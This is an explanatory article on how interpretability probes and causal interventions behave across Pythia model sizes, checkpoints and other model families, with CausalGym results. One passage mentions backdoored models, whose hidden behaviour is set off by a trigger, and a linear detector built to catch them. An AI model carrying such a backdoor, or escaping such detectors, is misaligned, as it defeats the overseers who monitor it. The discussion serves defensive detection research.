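# How interpretability methods perform across model sizes and training checkpoints

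## What probes and interventions measure, and why size and training matter

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work on language models looks for features, which are properties of the input that leave a consistent trace in the numbers the network computes, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a statement is true. Researchers mainly find these traces by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the numbers, or by altering the numbers while the model runs and recording how its output changes. Both methods yield a score, which researchers compare between small and large models, or between early and late points in one model's training. These comparisons are difficult to interpret because a score depends on the measuring method as well as the model, and size and training affect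 both.

### Layers, activations and checkpoints

A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position. Activations change with the input, but the model's parameters, the numbers the layers use to transform the vectors, come from training and stay the same across inputs.

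Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer in terms of its residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after a given layer is

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention part of the layer brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite.

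A model's width is the number of entries in its residual stream, and its depth is the number of layers. Pythia-70M, a small research model with 70 million parameters, has 6 layers and a width of 512. Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model with about 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them in many small steps so that the model better predicts its training text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one of those steps. The Pythia developers published checkpoints from step 0, before any learning, to step 143,000, when training ended.

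### Looking for the number of a noun

English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in number, so a language model has to follow this rule to continue a sentence correctly. In "The author near the senators is", the subject is "author", but a plural noun stands between it and the verb. *Under the Hood* (2018), an early study of how language models track agreement, calls such a noun an attractor. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) includes tests with such sentences, and a model passes an item only if it gives the correct verb the higher probability for both the singular and the plural subject. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) turned the tests into matched pairs that differ only in the number of the subject and the verb that should follow. For example, "The author near the senators" should lead to "is", and "The authors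 near the senators" to "are".

The model predicts the verb at the last token, here "senators". For it to favour "is", the residual stream at that position must carry the number of a noun three tokens earlier. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how this information travels in Pythia-70M. A plural noun is marked as plural from the start. Attention copies this information to the last token, either directly or through the token after the noun. At the last token, the information suppresses the singular verb forms that the model favours by default.

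Such a mark rarely sits in one entry of the vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the parameters that read and write it, would not change the model's behaviour, so single entries have no special status. Researchers therefore look for a feature direction, which is a direction in activation space along which singular sentences score high and plural sentences low. They are assuming that one direction is enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several properties that models encode in more complicated shapes.

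A probe is one way to find the direction. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines probing as training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "singular" if the total is above zero. The weights form the feature direction. A simpler method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation for plural sentences from the average for singular ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction step by step until changing the activation along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

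An intervention tests what a direction does. Arora and colleagues run the model on both sentences of a pair and note how far each activation extends along the direction. They then run the first sentence again with its value replaced by the other's:

new activation = old activation + (value in the other sentence − value in this sentence) × direction

The direction here has length 1. If "author" gives a value of 3 along it and "authors" a value of −2, the intervention moves the activation 5 units towards the plural and changes nothing at right angles to that direction. The measure of causal effect is the log odds-ratio. Suppose the model at first gives "is" four times the probability of "are", and after the intervention gives "are" twice the probability of "is". The odds have shifted by a factor of 8, so the score is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. A score of 0 means no effect.

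### Readable and used

For subject-verb agreement, probes and interventions often give consistent results. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) found a small set of directions that separates singular from plural subjects in BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. They then reflected the activations to the opposite side. BERT's verbs were 91% correct before the change and up to 85% incorrect after it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes a related 2022 experiment in which agreement got worse as more information about number was erased from BERT's activations.

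A probe alone could not have established this. "Author" and "authors" are different tokens, so their vectors differ from the first layer on, whether or not anything later depends on the difference. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every subject in the training examples was singular, so encoding whether a subject was singular or plural could not help with the task. A probe on one of these encoders still distinguished singular from plural subjects in new sentences with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the same encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. The probe could not have memorised the nouns, because its training and test sentences shared none of the relevant words. Some of the information came from the word vectors the encoders started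 with, but encoders that learned their word vectors from scratch also encoded properties their task did not need.

Later work compares, within one model, what a probe can read and what affects the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks the components of an activation by how heavily a probe relies on them and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's true-or-false answer. Changing components that only the probe relies on changes the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. Changing a smaller set of components that rank highly on both measures affects both. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also reports the opposite mismatch, in image models that count objects. At some positions in the middle layers, a probe recovers little about the count, but swapping the activations flips the model's answer. In the final layer, the count is easy to read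 at the positions of the objects, but swapping the activations there has no effect.

Interventions can also mislead, because a model may respond to a component that it doesn't ordinarily use for the task. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a component in Pythia-70M that consistently produces plural verbs when they set it high. But when a relative clause separated subject and verb, the component's ordinary values followed the noun inside the clause, not the subject of the sentence, so the model did not use it for that agreement. An intervention with no effect is also inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

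### Three explanations for a changing score

Arora and colleagues applied these methods to Pythia models of nine sizes on 29 grammatical tasks. Interventions along probe directions had an average causal effect of 1.16 in the 14-million-parameter model, 3.66 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 3.42 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. At least three factors could produce this pattern, separately or together.

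The model may represent the property differently. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for components of the word vectors that affect agreement across a relative clause. They found eight in Pythia-70M, three in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B, and interpreted this as simplification with scale. That is plausible but far from certain, because the three models come from different developers and differ in training data and design as well as size. Model suites, which are sets of models that share a recipe and training data, remove some of those differences.

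The model may also have become better at the task. Average accuracy on the 29 tasks rose from 62% in the smallest Pythia model to 89% in the largest that Arora and colleagues tested, where chance is 50%. This improvement can raise the log odds-ratio even when the representation stays the same. If an intervention works perfectly, the model treats "author" exactly as it would treat "authors", and the score equals the model's log odds for the correct verb in the first sentence plus its log odds for the correct verb in the second. A model that gives the correct verb three times the probability of the wrong one in both sentences scores 2.2, while a model that gives it twenty times the probability scores 6.0. The intervention is equally complete in both models, so the scores differ only because the second model is more confident.

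Finally, the method may perform differently, and it can err in either direction. A linear probe has one weight for every entry of the activation, so it has more freedom to fit its training data in a wider model. Arora and colleagues trained on 400 examples per task. If those points are in general position, a linear probe at a width of 512 can fit any labels, even random ones. At a width of 128, that of the smallest Pythia model, it can almost never fit random labels. Testing on held-out examples reveals much of this overfitting, and control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, are meant to catch more of it. Extra freedom can also hide differences between layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on all 4,096 entries of Chameleon-7B's activations distinguished two kinds of task with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers.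 The wording of the tasks was enough to separate them, so the result doesn't indicate where the model does the relevant work.

Settings tuned on one model can also be wrong for another. Probes usually include a penalty on large weights, and researchers must choose its strength. In the three smallest Pythia models, the best strength that Arora and colleagues found was 10 at a width of 128, 100 at a width of 256 and 1,000 at a width of 512. If they had used the smallest model's setting for Pythia-70M, they would have measured an effect of 2.08 instead of 2.70, almost a quarter lower, in the same model. They ran the full search only on those three models and extrapolated the trend to choose two candidate settings for each larger one. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a low-compute search to shortlist components in Pythia-70M, but that search missed important components in Gemma and Llama. They found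 these only by testing every candidate in the word vectors.

All three explanations apply to training as well as to size. Between two checkpoints, a feature may form or move, the model's accuracy may rise, and the method may no longer fit. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one checkpoint degrades at another because the model's internal directions drift. Reusing the old probe therefore tests whether the direction has stayed in place, while training a new probe at each checkpoint tests whether any usable direction exists. The two approaches can produce quite different curves for the same model. Flexible methods add a complication at the start of training, because DAS finds a causal effect in Pythia-1B even at step 0, when the parameters are still random.

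These ambiguities matter because researchers mostly develop their methods on small or finished models but intend them for wider use. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. According to Barez and colleagues, most interpretability research treats the trained model as static. The same survey describes a linear detector for models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. In more than 99% of comparisons, the detector ranked an input that set off the behaviour above one that did not. A developer who wants such a detector for a much larger model, or for one still in training, needs to know whether a drop in its score means that the warning sign has gone or that the detector no longer fits the model.

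## Choosing models so that size, training and architecture can be told apart

Choosing models carefully rules out some explanations for a change in a method's score. If a small and a large model were trained on the same text, differences in data cannot explain why a probe works better on one of them. No two released models differ only in size, but models in the same suite come close. The open research group EleutherAI built the Pythia suite for such comparisons.

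### The Pythia suite

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, presented transformers of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They put consistency ahead of performance, using one design for every size even where they expected it to hurt the smaller models. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. EleutherAI later added models with 14 million and 31 million parameters.

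Within each version of the suite, models of all sizes process the same text in the same order, so the 70M and 12B models have processed the same text by step 20,000. One training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Training lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, which is slightly less than one pass through the Pile and about one and a half passes through the deduplicated copy. The developers published 154 checkpoints per model: step 0, each power of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Researchers can also look up the text in any batch and relate a change between two checkpoints to the text the model processed between them.

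Older sets of models offer less control. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often treat the GPT-Neo models as a suite, although the models differ in tokeniser, data order and details of architecture. When training of a BLOOM model broke down, its developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the text responsible, so the BLOOM models were not all trained on exactly the same data. In the original release of Pythia, EleutherAI trained three sizes with batches twice as large as the others and used a different learning-rate schedule for the two largest models. It later retrained the whole suite to remove these differences, but the old models are still available under names ending in "v0".

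The model card of EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* lists the dimensions of all ten Pythia sizes. Attention heads are the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer.

| Model | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Parameters outside the embeddings | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 1.2 million | 0.001 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 4.7 million | 0.001 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 18.9 million | 0.001 |
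| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 85.1 million | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 302 million | 0.0003 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 806 million | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 1.21 billion | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 2.52 billion | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 6.44 billion | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 11.3 billion | 0.00012 |

### What changes along with size

The parameter counts in the model names include the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors back into token probabilities. Most of the small models' parameters are in the embeddings. Only 27% of the 70M model's parameters lie outside them, compared with 96% of the 12B model's. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size by the count without embeddings for most analyses. This choice affects how steep a trend looks, because from 14M to 12B the total count grows about 840-fold, while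 the count without embeddings grows about 9,500-fold.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, peaks about eight times higher in the three smallest models than in the two largest. If a feature appears at a later step in a larger model, its smaller updates may be part of the reason. Using one rate for all sizes would not solve this, because a rate that suits a small model can make a large one's training unstable.

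Training every model on the same amount of text also leaves them at different stages of training. By the last step, the 70M model has processed about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model about 25. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule for dividing computing power between model size and data, the recommended ratio is roughly 20. The 410M model reaches that ratio, at 8.2 billion tokens, after about 4,000 of its 143,000 steps. Small models may even get worse when trained past the recommended amount. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found in *PolyPythias* that accuracy on standard tasks fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they tested below 410M, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Comparing final checkpoints therefore means comparing small models trained far past the recommended amount with large ones that have barely reached it.

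EleutherAI trained the 1B model in a number format called bf16 and the other models in fp16. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes with less precision. According to a copy of the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome*, an index of software projects, the developers switched the 1B model to bf16 because its loss (its prediction error) jumped late in training in fp16 and they could not fix it.

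One of the 1B model's checkpoints is also wrong. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) examined how parameters move between checkpoints and found that the file for step 116,000 appears to come from a different training run. The parameters at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly the same, but those in the step 116,000 file do not fit between them. The error dates from the first upload, so a plot of scores across the 1B checkpoints may show a false jump at that step. Wang and colleagues discarded every measurement that involved the file and left the 1B model out of all their comparisons across sizes. This matters for the results of Arora and colleagues, who measured a slightly larger causal effect in the 1B model than in the 6.9B model. Because there is only one run at each size and the 1B model was trained differently, that gap is weak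 evidence that the effect declines with scale.

The smallest and largest Pythia models may differ from the rest in more than size. EleutherAI's model card describes a 14M model trained on the deduplicated Pile. According to Pythia Paths, an unsigned online guide to the suite, the names "pythia-14m" and "pythia-31m" referred to models trained on that data until February 2026, when models trained on the standard Pile replaced them. If so, earlier studies that loaded these models by name and compared them with larger models trained on the standard Pile changed the data as well as the size. Using the deduplicated version of every model avoids this. The guide also reports that the 6.9B and 12B models used a different method to set their initial random parameters, which matters most for comparisons at step 0.

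### Separating width from depth

From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, width grows 40-fold and depth sixfold. Greater width lets a linear probe fit its training data more freely, while greater depth gives researchers more layers to try. Someone who reports only the best layer gets six times as many chances at a high score in a 36-layer model as in a 6-layer one.

The 410M, 1B and 1.4B models help separate these effects because size and depth do not rise together across them. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, but the 1.4B model is twice as wide. The 1B model has the same width as the 1.4B model, 2,048, but only 16 layers. If a score depends mainly on width, the 1B and 1.4B models should score alike and the 410M model should differ. If it depends mainly on depth, the 410M and 1.4B models should score alike and the 1B model should differ. If it depends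 on the number of parameters, the 1B model's score should be between the other two.

This test is rough. The learning rate drops by a third between the 410M and 1.4B models. The 1B and 1.4B models are the only pair in the suite with the same width and different depths, but they also differ in learning rate, number format and number of heads. An effect that appears only in the 1B model could come from any of these differences.

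Width alone is easier to study in the smallest models. The 14M, 31M and 70M models all have 6 layers and the same peak learning rate, while their width doubles twice, from 128 to 512. The deduplicated versions of all three also share the same training data. But models this small do poorly on many tasks, including the grammatical tests of Arora and colleagues, so there may be little behaviour for an intervention to change.

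### Checkpoints and repeated runs

Comparing checkpoints of one model holds size, architecture and starting parameters fixed. The amount of training text varies, as intended, but so does the learning rate. In Pythia, the learning rate rises for the first 1,430 steps, then gradually falls to a tenth of its peak. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes at successive checkpoints and found that the directions the probes used changed most around step 2,000 and progressively less afterward, roughly in line with the learning rate. A direction may change little between late checkpoints because training has converged on it, or only because the updates have become small.

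The spacing of checkpoints also limits what a researcher can observe. According to van der Wal and colleagues, linguistic information develops mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but Pythia has only ten checkpoints in that range. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) published *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, a rerun of the 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps from 100 to 3,000, then every 200 steps to 10,000. Its loss differed from that of EleutherAI's deduplicated 160M model by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. Two runs at the same early step can therefore be at quite different points in learning, and some researchers match models by loss or behaviour instead of by step.

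Repeated training runs show how much of a difference between models is due to chance. Each run uses the same recipe but a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more runs of each of the five Pythia sizes up to 410M, adding about 7,000 checkpoints and bringing the total to ten runs per size. If a probe's score varies by 3 points across the ten 160M models, a 2-point gap between one 160M model and one 410M model could be due to chance.

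Runs can have similar accuracy and still behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that models of the same size gave to individual multiple-choice questions. Their measure of agreement is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5, although the models' accuracies were close. Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy. Their parameter statistics departed from the normal pattern long before their accuracy fell. A researcher who happened to use one of these runs to compare sizes would mistake a training failure for an effect of size.

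In most of these runs, the seed changes both the starting parameters and the training text. The software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection includes six further 160M models, in which the seed changes only the data order for three and only the starting parameters for the other three. At 14M and 31M, the collection lists models trained on deduplicated data as the originals, but the nine added runs at each size used the standard Pile. It is therefore safer to compare the added runs with one another than with the originals.

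The larger Pythia models have no public repeated runs. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and chose to train one copy of each model. A trend from 1B to 12B therefore rests on one run per size, and the variation between runs at 410M and below gives only a rough idea of how much results for the larger models could differ by chance.

### Other architectures trained on the same data

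Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models. Attention lets a transformer use every earlier token directly, whereas a recurrent model carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates with each token. *Mamba* (2023) compared Mamba models with Pythia and RWKV models trained with the same tokeniser and dataset for the same 300 billion tokens. The match was incomplete because the RWKV models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and the others on 2,048.

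*Eagle and Finch* (2024) added a newer version, RWKV-6, with 170 million parameters and the same depth and width as Pythia-160M. It was also trained on the Pile with the Pythia tokeniser, but on 330 billion tokens. Average accuracy on a set of standard tasks was 50.7% for RWKV-6, 50.1% for Mamba, 47.9% for Pythia and 47.7% for the older RWKV-4.

Models trained on the same data can still differ in quality. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) compared the perplexity of Mamba, Pythia and RWKV models at several sizes. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Mamba had the lowest at every size, followed by Pythia and then RWKV, except among the smallest models, where Pythia and RWKV tied. If a probe scores higher on Mamba than on Pythia, the architecture may represent the property more clearly, or Mamba may have learned more from the same text. The Pythia baseline is also uncertain.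 On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the paper *Mamba* reports 33.0% accuracy for Pythia-160M, while *Eagle and Finch* reports 38.8% for a Pythia model of similar size. The two papers may have used different versions of the model.

Another option is to train all the architectures from scratch. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) did this with Pythia-160M, Mamba-130M and RWKV-169M, training each on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the Pythia tokeniser and the same sequence length and batch size. It used six seeds per architecture and saved ten checkpoints per run, from step 10 to step 4,000. Six seeds give a much better estimate of chance variation than one released model per architecture, but the runs are short. The 4,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens, as many as the original Pythia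 models process in their first 1,000 steps. The design can show whether architectures learn in a similar order early on, but not whether they do so during the other 99% of a full Pythia run.

Some interpretability methods also have no direct equivalent in another architecture. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes how a Mamba layer moves information between positions with a convolution, which mixes nearby tokens, and a state that it updates selectively. RWKV alternates modules that mix information across positions with modules that transform each position. Neither has attention heads like Pythia's, but both have a residual stream, so researchers can still probe it and intervene on it. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared features in Pythia and Mamba using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few learned directions at a time, and reached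 nearly the same conclusions when it replaced Mamba with RWKV-169M. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12, so a researcher has to match layers by relative depth, such as halfway through each model, rather than by number.

### Comparing Qwen, Gemma and Llama

Many studies compare models from different companies because these are more capable than Pythia and closer to the systems people use, but differences in their results can have several causes. In the comparison by Solinsky and Pakhomov, for example, Pythia-70M learned from 300 billion tokens, Gemma-2-2B from about 2 trillion and Llama-3.1-8B from about 15 trillion. Google also trained Gemma-2-2B to imitate the output probabilities of a larger model, whereas Pythia learned only from text. The drop in the number of components that affect agreement could therefore reflect the extra training text as well as the extra size.

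Tokenisers also differ. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3's about 128,000 and Gemma 2's about 256,000. One tokeniser may keep a plural noun as a single token while another splits it and marks the plural only on the second piece. A probe for grammatical number at the first piece would then fail, even if the model handles number well. Restricting the test to words that are single tokens in every model removes this problem but favours common words.

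Even within one company's family, size is seldom the only difference between models. Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 by cutting down a larger model and training the result partly on the outputs of larger models. A feature direction in the 1B model may therefore be inherited from those models, and might not develop in a model of that size trained only on text. Most families also include versions with post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Alibaba post-trained the smaller Qwen3 models largely on the outputs of bigger ones, so the assistant versions differ in training method as well as size. Comparing base models, which have not been post-trained, removes this source of variation. Comparing the base and assistant versions of one model isolates the effect of post-training, but researchers cannot tell which part of post-training caused a change without access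 to the data.

Differences between model families are hard to attribute to a cause, but agreement across families is still informative. If a method works in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models alike, its success does not depend on one company's data or tokeniser.

### What OLMo adds, and how far findings carry over

The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. OLMo 2 has four sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 has two, 7 billion and 32 billion. These models were trained on trillions of tokens and are much closer to current practice than Pythia. OLMo 2 7B is about as large as Pythia-6.9B but was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, more than thirteen times as many. The institute also documents post-training, and OLMo 3 includes checkpoints from its successive stages, so researchers can follow a feature from random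 initialisation to the finished assistant.

OLMo is less suitable than Pythia for isolating the effect of size. It has fewer sizes and none below 1 billion parameters, where repeated training runs are practical. In OLMo 2, the amount of training text also grows with size, from about 4 trillion tokens for the 7B model to about 6 trillion for the 32B model. Training starts on broad web data and then switches to a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text, so checkpoints from before and after the switch differ in the kind of data as well as the amount. The developers made the final 7B, 13B and 32B OLMo 2 base models by averaging the parameters of several runs of this last stage. Those models therefore do not lie on any single training path, and a feature could change at the very end because of the averaging.

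A pattern found in Pythia may be absent from OLMo because their architectures differ. In each Pythia layer, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the MLP cannot use attention's output until the next layer. In OLMo 2 and Llama, the MLP runs after attention and can use its output in the same layer. A step that takes two layers in Pythia might therefore take one in these models, so a finding about the layer where a feature appears may not transfer.

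Even within a suite, a finding from one model size or checkpoint may not hold at another. Biderman and colleagues examined whether Pythia models do better on arithmetic and factual questions whose terms are common in the training data. They found a clear link only after step 65,000, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

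## Scoring feature directions by their causal effect, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters

In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing a feature direction on nine Pythia models, using the same tasks, number of examples and score at every size. The same method had the largest raw causal effect in small and large models, but the best method differed between them after the scores were corrected for what each method can achieve with arbitrary labels.

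### The tasks

CausalGym adapts SyntaxGym, a collection of 33 sets of grammatical tests. Each set has fewer than 50 items, too few to train a method and test it on new sentences. SyntaxGym also compares correct sentences with incorrect ones. An interchange intervention replaces part of one sentence's activation with the matching part from another, and it needs two correct sentences that call for different next words. Arora and colleagues therefore cut each item into regions, such as the subject and the prepositional phrase, and recombined regions from different items to generate many new pairs. They left out two sets that did not yield pairs of correct sentences, merged six sets on reflexive pronouns into three, and added a new task on the gender of pronouns. This gave them 29 tasks in five groups.

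| Group | Tasks | What the model must track | Example pair | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | Number or gender of the subject | The guard / guards that hated the manager | is / are |
| Licensing | 7 | An earlier word that permits a later one | No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown | any / some |
| Garden paths | 6 | Which of two readings a sentence has | While the students dressed, / dressed the comedian | was / for |
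| Gross syntactic state | 4 | Whether a main clause is still to come | While the / The lawyers lost the plans | they / full stop |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | A gap that an earlier question word leaves | I know that / what the uncle grabbed | him / full stop |

For each task, Arora and colleagues generated 200 training pairs and used each in both directions, for 400 examples. They tested on 50 new pairs, again in both directions. No test sentence appears in the training set, but words can recur because the templates draw on a limited vocabulary. A method could therefore do well partly by learning which words belong to which class.

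### Seven ways to choose a direction

Each method produces a direction, and Arora and colleagues then apply the same intervention with all of them, replacing the activation's value along that direction with the value from the other sentence of the pair. Three of the methods are the linear probe, difference-in-means and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a random direction and adjusts it over 100 training steps to make the other sentence's next word as likely as possible. The other four work as follows:

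- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the difference-in-means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. This gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a class.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the class labels.
- k-means sorts the activations into two clusters, also without labels, and subtracts one cluster's average from the other's.
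- A random vector provides a baseline.

DAS is the only one of the seven methods that uses the model's output during training. The probe, difference-in-means and LDA use the class labels but no information about what the model does with the activations.

### From one intervention to one score

The causal effect of an intervention is the log odds-ratio, which measures how far the intervention shifts the odds between the two possible next words. A method's score at one layer and one position is the average log odds-ratio over all test examples.

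Arora and colleagues calculate a method's overall score by taking its highest score at any position in each layer and averaging these over the layers. For example, if a method's highest scores in a two-layer model are 3.0 at "author" in layer 1 and 2.0 at "senators" in layer 2, its overall score is 2.5. They score methods this way because information about the subject has to pass through the residual stream at every layer to reach the output, so a good method should find it somewhere in each one.

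Averaging over layers avoids giving deeper models extra chances at a high score, but it can lower the score when a layer holds the same information at several positions, because changing it at one position may have little effect. Choosing the best position on the test examples inflates scores, but probably only slightly, since random directions go through the same selection and never average more than 0.05.

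### Control tasks

A high score may reflect the method's flexibility rather than anything the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and trained probes to predict that tag wherever the word appeared. Random tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

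A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off part of the input during training, did not help on this task.

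Ranking two representations by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer and that the probe relies on this. The same reversal could occur when comparing a small model with a large one.

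Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check on a probe, and researchers now adapt the control labels to the shortcut they are worried about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the step. The paper's control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same step. The score is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

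The control's weakness is that it assumes only the probe, and not the model, can contribute to learning random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model itself reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. It would rank worst in the comparison by selectivity, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. If larger models make words easier to memorise, selectivity could fall with size even when the models encode grammar just as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and reports that this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

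### "Dog" and "give"

Interventions need a different control, because their score depends on the model's output. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a variant of DAS to shift the output of a 7-billion-parameter model with random parameters towards the words "dog" and "give" instead of the intended "yes" and "no". An untrained model has no mechanism for either pair of words, so they concluded that the structure DAS found had arisen by chance. They added that very large models might be more prone to this.

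Arora and colleagues built control tasks by replacing the answer words with unrelated ones. In the pronoun gender task, they replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", and they relabelled the other 28 tasks in the same way. For every layer and position, they subtracted the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one, then computed the overall score from these differences.

The new labels keep the two classes intact, unlike Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Masculine names still share a label, and only the words that the model should produce are arbitrary. The control therefore tests whether a direction moves the model towards the right words specifically. DAS learns a new direction for "dog" and "give", whereas the probe and difference-in-means keep the same direction because they never use the output words.

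### Results by size

The table gives averages over the 29 tasks for the three strongest methods.

| Model | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | Difference-in-means, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference-in-means, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 31M | 5.82 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.03 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
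| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 2.8B | 8.88 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

The seven methods rank in the same order by raw effect in all nine models: DAS, probe, difference-in-means, k-means, PCA, LDA, random. PCA and k-means peak at about 2.2 in the 410M model, and LDA never exceeds 0.37.

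The effect of DAS rises from 3.94 in the 14M model to 10.74 in the 1B model and is 9.95 in the 6.9B model. These scores are natural logarithms, so in the 1B model DAS shifts the odds between the two words by a factor of about 46,000, compared with about 39 for the probe. DAS also changes the output far more than replacing the entire activation with that of the other sentence, which scores 4.23, a factor of about 69.

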